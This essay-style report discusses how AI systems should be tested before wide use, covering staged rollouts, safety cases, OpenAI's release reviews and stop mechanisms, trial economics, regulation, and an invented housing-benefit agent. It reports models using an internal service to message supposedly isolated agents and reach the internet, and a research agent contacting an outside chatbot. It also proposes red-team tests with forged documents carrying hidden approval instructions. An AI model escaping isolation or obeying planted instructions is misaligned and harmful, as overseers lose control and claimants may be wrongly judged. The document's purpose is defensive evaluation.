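Because errors in a widely used model can occur everywhere at once, developers should introduce updates gradually. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and installs an update that gets 1% of them wrong. After ten days, the update has made 1,000 errors. If the service had first applied it to 5% of requests, it would have made 50. Reviewers who checked 100 of the updated model's responses a day would expect to find one error a day either way, so the gradual rollout would prevent most of the harm without delaying the discovery of errors.

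### Catastrophic harms and OpenAI's release reviews

A developer would need about 30 million tasks without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in ten million tasks. Even that would reveal little about the risk from a new kind of attack or a more capable model. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

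A developer might argue in a safety case that an agent cannot leak patients' records because its computer has no internet connection and a monitor stops the agent if a connection appears. Testers can count how often the monitor catches planted attempts. But multiplying the failure rates of the two safeguards gives the overall risk only if they fail independently. Assuming that they do is dangerous, because safeguards can fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used one internal service, meant for downloading software components, both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated and to reach the internet.

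OpenAI tightened its requirements after that incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes these reviews in detail.

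| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in a sealed environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the event |

Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of employees' work with the company's coding assistant. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and re-examines alerts from the internal stage. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

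These reviews assess whether a model is likely to cause serious harm, through its own behaviour or through misuse, and whether the safeguards would prevent it. They don't measure whether patients do better when a clinic uses the model. Internal use tests the model's behaviour, but OpenAI's employees are unlike nurses or benefit officers, and the reviews that 日本時事新聞 describes don't compare results with and without the model. A model could pass them all and still give advice that helps nobody. A hospital therefore needs its own evidence of benefit, though a good hospital trial would not replace OpenAI's reviews.

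Other organisations could copy OpenAI's stop mechanism. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running. For research on OpenAI's most advanced models, output also stops if the central system fails.

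### The case against the full pipeline

The most serious objection is that delay causes deaths. Suppose a medical system would prevent 20 deaths a month if it works and cause 10 a month if it doesn't, and there is an even chance that it works. Immediate use everywhere would save 5 lives a month on average. In a trial, half the patients would get the system, so the average would be 2.5. Afterwards, the health service would keep the system only if it worked, which would save 10 lives a month on average. The table shows how long the system must stay in use, counting from the start of the trial, for the trial to save more lives than immediate use.

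| Chance that the system works | Six-month trial | Two-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 3 years |
| 90% | Nearly 5 years | 19 years |

The objection is therefore right in some cases. A two-year trial makes little sense for a version that its maker will replace after 18 months, or for one that almost certainly works. But a six-month trial of a doubtful system is worth running even if the system lasts only a year. These figures assume that the trial's result is correct and that nobody would notice the harm without it. They also ignore anything developers learn from the trial about the next version. Developers should hesitate to claim a 90% chance of success, given how many accurate rules and well-liked AI advisers have shown no clear benefit.

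Some developers would prefer to learn by releasing a product gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from "iterative deployment" as a principle. Gradual release can produce good evidence, but only if someone measures outcomes and keeps a comparison group. Epic's first sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before an independent study exposed its weaknesses. A stepped-wedge rollout would provide a comparison group with little delay.

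A heavy testing burden also favours large companies. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring requires 20% more computing during development, which is likely to raise the barrier to entry. Outcome trials would add to the cost. Public test sites and cheap trial designs, such as the Nigerian study's, could help smaller firms. They would only partly offset the advantage of large firms, which can spread the cost of a trial over more customers.

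Finally, staff may already be using unapproved tools. If nurses consult a chatbot on their phones, blocking a better official system for two years could make care worse. The comparison group in a trial should therefore reflect what staff actually do, including their use of chatbots. But this argument against delay applies only to systems that give advice. Private chatbots cannot send prescriptions to a pharmacy, so nurses' use of them does not justify letting an untested agent do so.

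Together, these objections make a good case against demanding the same evidence for everything. The evidence required should depend on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it in time.

| Action | Example | Minimum evidence before wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | Drafting a letter that staff will edit | Written scope, a local accuracy check and a log of corrections |
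| Serious, but a person decides | Suggesting a diagnosis | External validation, a silent trial and an impact study |
| Automatic, but limited and reversible | Paying a small invoice after a day's delay | External validation, a silent trial, stage gates and a stopping rule |
| Automatic, serious and hard to undo | Stopping a patient's medicine | All of these, plus a randomised trial of the agent acting alone |
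| Potentially catastrophic | Controlling equipment in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses | A safety case, however good the other results |

Developers should judge an action's reversibility by its effects on people, not by whether the software can undo it. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, but by then its owner may have missed a rent payment.

### Who could require the tests

Developers know their systems best and control which version people use, but they lose money when a test delays a sale. Outside assessors can reduce this conflict of interest. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommended safeguards, company leaders could reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will examine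 its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This is the nearest equivalent to independent validation, though the assessments cover safety rather than benefit to users.

The institution that deploys a system can act soonest because it can refuse to buy it. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) describes a proposal for hospitals to keep AI formularies, modelled on their lists of approved drugs. A hospital would check each tool against local standards before listing it and track its performance afterwards. Large hospitals could do this now, but small clinics have too few staff and patients and would need to rely on a shared list.

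Regulators can require evidence from every seller, so a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. The FDA's De Novo pathway, for new kinds of device, is already stricter than the 510(k) route that most AI devices take. Abulibdeh and colleagues explain that De Novo requires a maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Under 510(k), a maker shows that its device is equivalent to an earlier one, so gaps in the evidence can pass from each device to the next. If a device can be one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor could be five points less accurate than the original. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new version with the one that went through a trial.

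Laws on the most advanced models address a different problem, catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that 12 companies have published frameworks for managing it, and that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and European rules, covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

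Insurers could charge less for a system with good trial results, but they set prices from past claims, and new systems have few. Insurers might also exclude AI from their policies, and they have no financial reason to prevent harms for which nobody sues.

Dividing the work is the most practical arrangement. Buyers should contractually require local validation, a silent trial and notice of every change to the system. Regulators should require outcome trials for serious actions that a system takes without approval, because few buyers could run one alone. Developers should produce the safety case, since only they have full access to the model. Outsiders should be free to publish criticisms of the safety case.

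### An invented example: deciding benefit claims

Suppose a national agency receives 400,000 claims for housing benefit a year, and caseworkers refuse a quarter of them. The agency wants an AI agent to read each claimant's form, payslips and tenancy agreement, then recommend approval or refusal, or refer the claim to a caseworker. A tenant who is wrongly approved ends up with a debt to repay, but one who is wrongly refused can lose their home. The agency therefore decides that the agent may eventually approve claims alone, but that a caseworker will decide every refusal. It judges one wrong approval to be as bad as 19 needless referrals, so the agent must refer a claim instead of approving it if there is at least a 5% chance that the claimant is ineligible.

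| Stage | Comparator | Sample | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Caseworkers' decisions on the same claims | 2,000 past claims not used to tune the agent | Fewer errors than caseworkers |
| External validation | Caseworkers' decisions on the same claims | 12,000 consecutive claims from six other offices | Fewer errors overall, and confidence at every office that the agent makes no more than two extra errors per 100 claims |
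| Silent trial | Caseworkers' decisions on the same live claims | 3,000 claims | At most 19 late or missing outputs, and still fewer errors than caseworkers |
| Impact study, with a caseworker approving each decision | Claims randomly assigned to caseworkers working without the agent | 3,200 claims per group | Clearly fewer tenants behind on rent after three months |
| Agent approves small claims alone | Claims randomly assigned to caseworkers | 4,750 of the agent's approvals, checked in full | At most one serious overpayment |
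| Routine use | 1% of claims, randomly assigned to caseworkers | 4,000 tenants per group each year | Return to full approval if the benefit disappears or serious errors reach a set limit |

In the external validation, specialists can measure the difference between the agent's and the caseworkers' error rates by judging only the claims on which the two disagree. A claimant is either entitled or not, so when they disagree, one of them must be wrong. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, which does not affect the difference. Suppose caseworkers get 6% of claims wrong and the agent 5%, with both wrong on 1%. They will then disagree on 9% of claims, so specialists would judge 1,080 of the 12,000, without knowing who made which decision. Specialists should also check a sample of the agreements to find errors that the agent and the caseworkers share. If the agent refers a claim, the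 caseworker's decision counts for both.

With 2,000 claims per office, the 95% confidence interval for the difference at each office is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. The agency should include offices where many claimants speak little English. According to epocrates, trials of AI medical devices often left such people out.

If 19 of 3,000 outputs in the silent trial were late or missing, the upper limit for the true rate would be just under 1%. The trial is unlikely to include claimants who try to trick the agent, because claimants don't yet know that software will read their documents. Testers should therefore submit forged payslips and tenancy agreements containing hidden instructions to approve the claim. Restricting what the agent can approve on its own would limit the loss from any trick the testers miss.

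The impact study measures rent arrears because quicker decisions do little good if tenants still fall behind. With 3,200 claims in each group, the agency has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the arrears rate from 10% to 8%. If the agency only wanted to save staff time, it could instead require evidence that arrears rise by no more than a stated amount, but it would have to choose that goal before seeing the results.

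For the agent's first unsupervised approvals, specialists obtain records from employers and landlords to find facts missing from the claim. Checking 4,750 approvals at 20 minutes each takes about 1,600 hours, or roughly one person's working year. In routine use, contacting 4,000 tenants from each group gives the agency a nearly 90% chance each year of detecting a two-point difference in arrears. The drawback is that about 80 households a year fall behind on rent who would not have done so with the agent.

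If people stay in charge of refusals, caseworkers will have to review 100,000 claims a year. At 20 minutes each, this would occupy about 20 of them full-time. They should reach their own decision before seeing the agent's. The agency might later want to save those salaries by letting the agent refuse claims alone. It would need a trial with about 13,800 people in each group to detect a rise in evictions from 2% to 2.5% among refused claimants. If the rise were real, the trial would cause about 69 evictions, so the agency would do better to keep the caseworkers.
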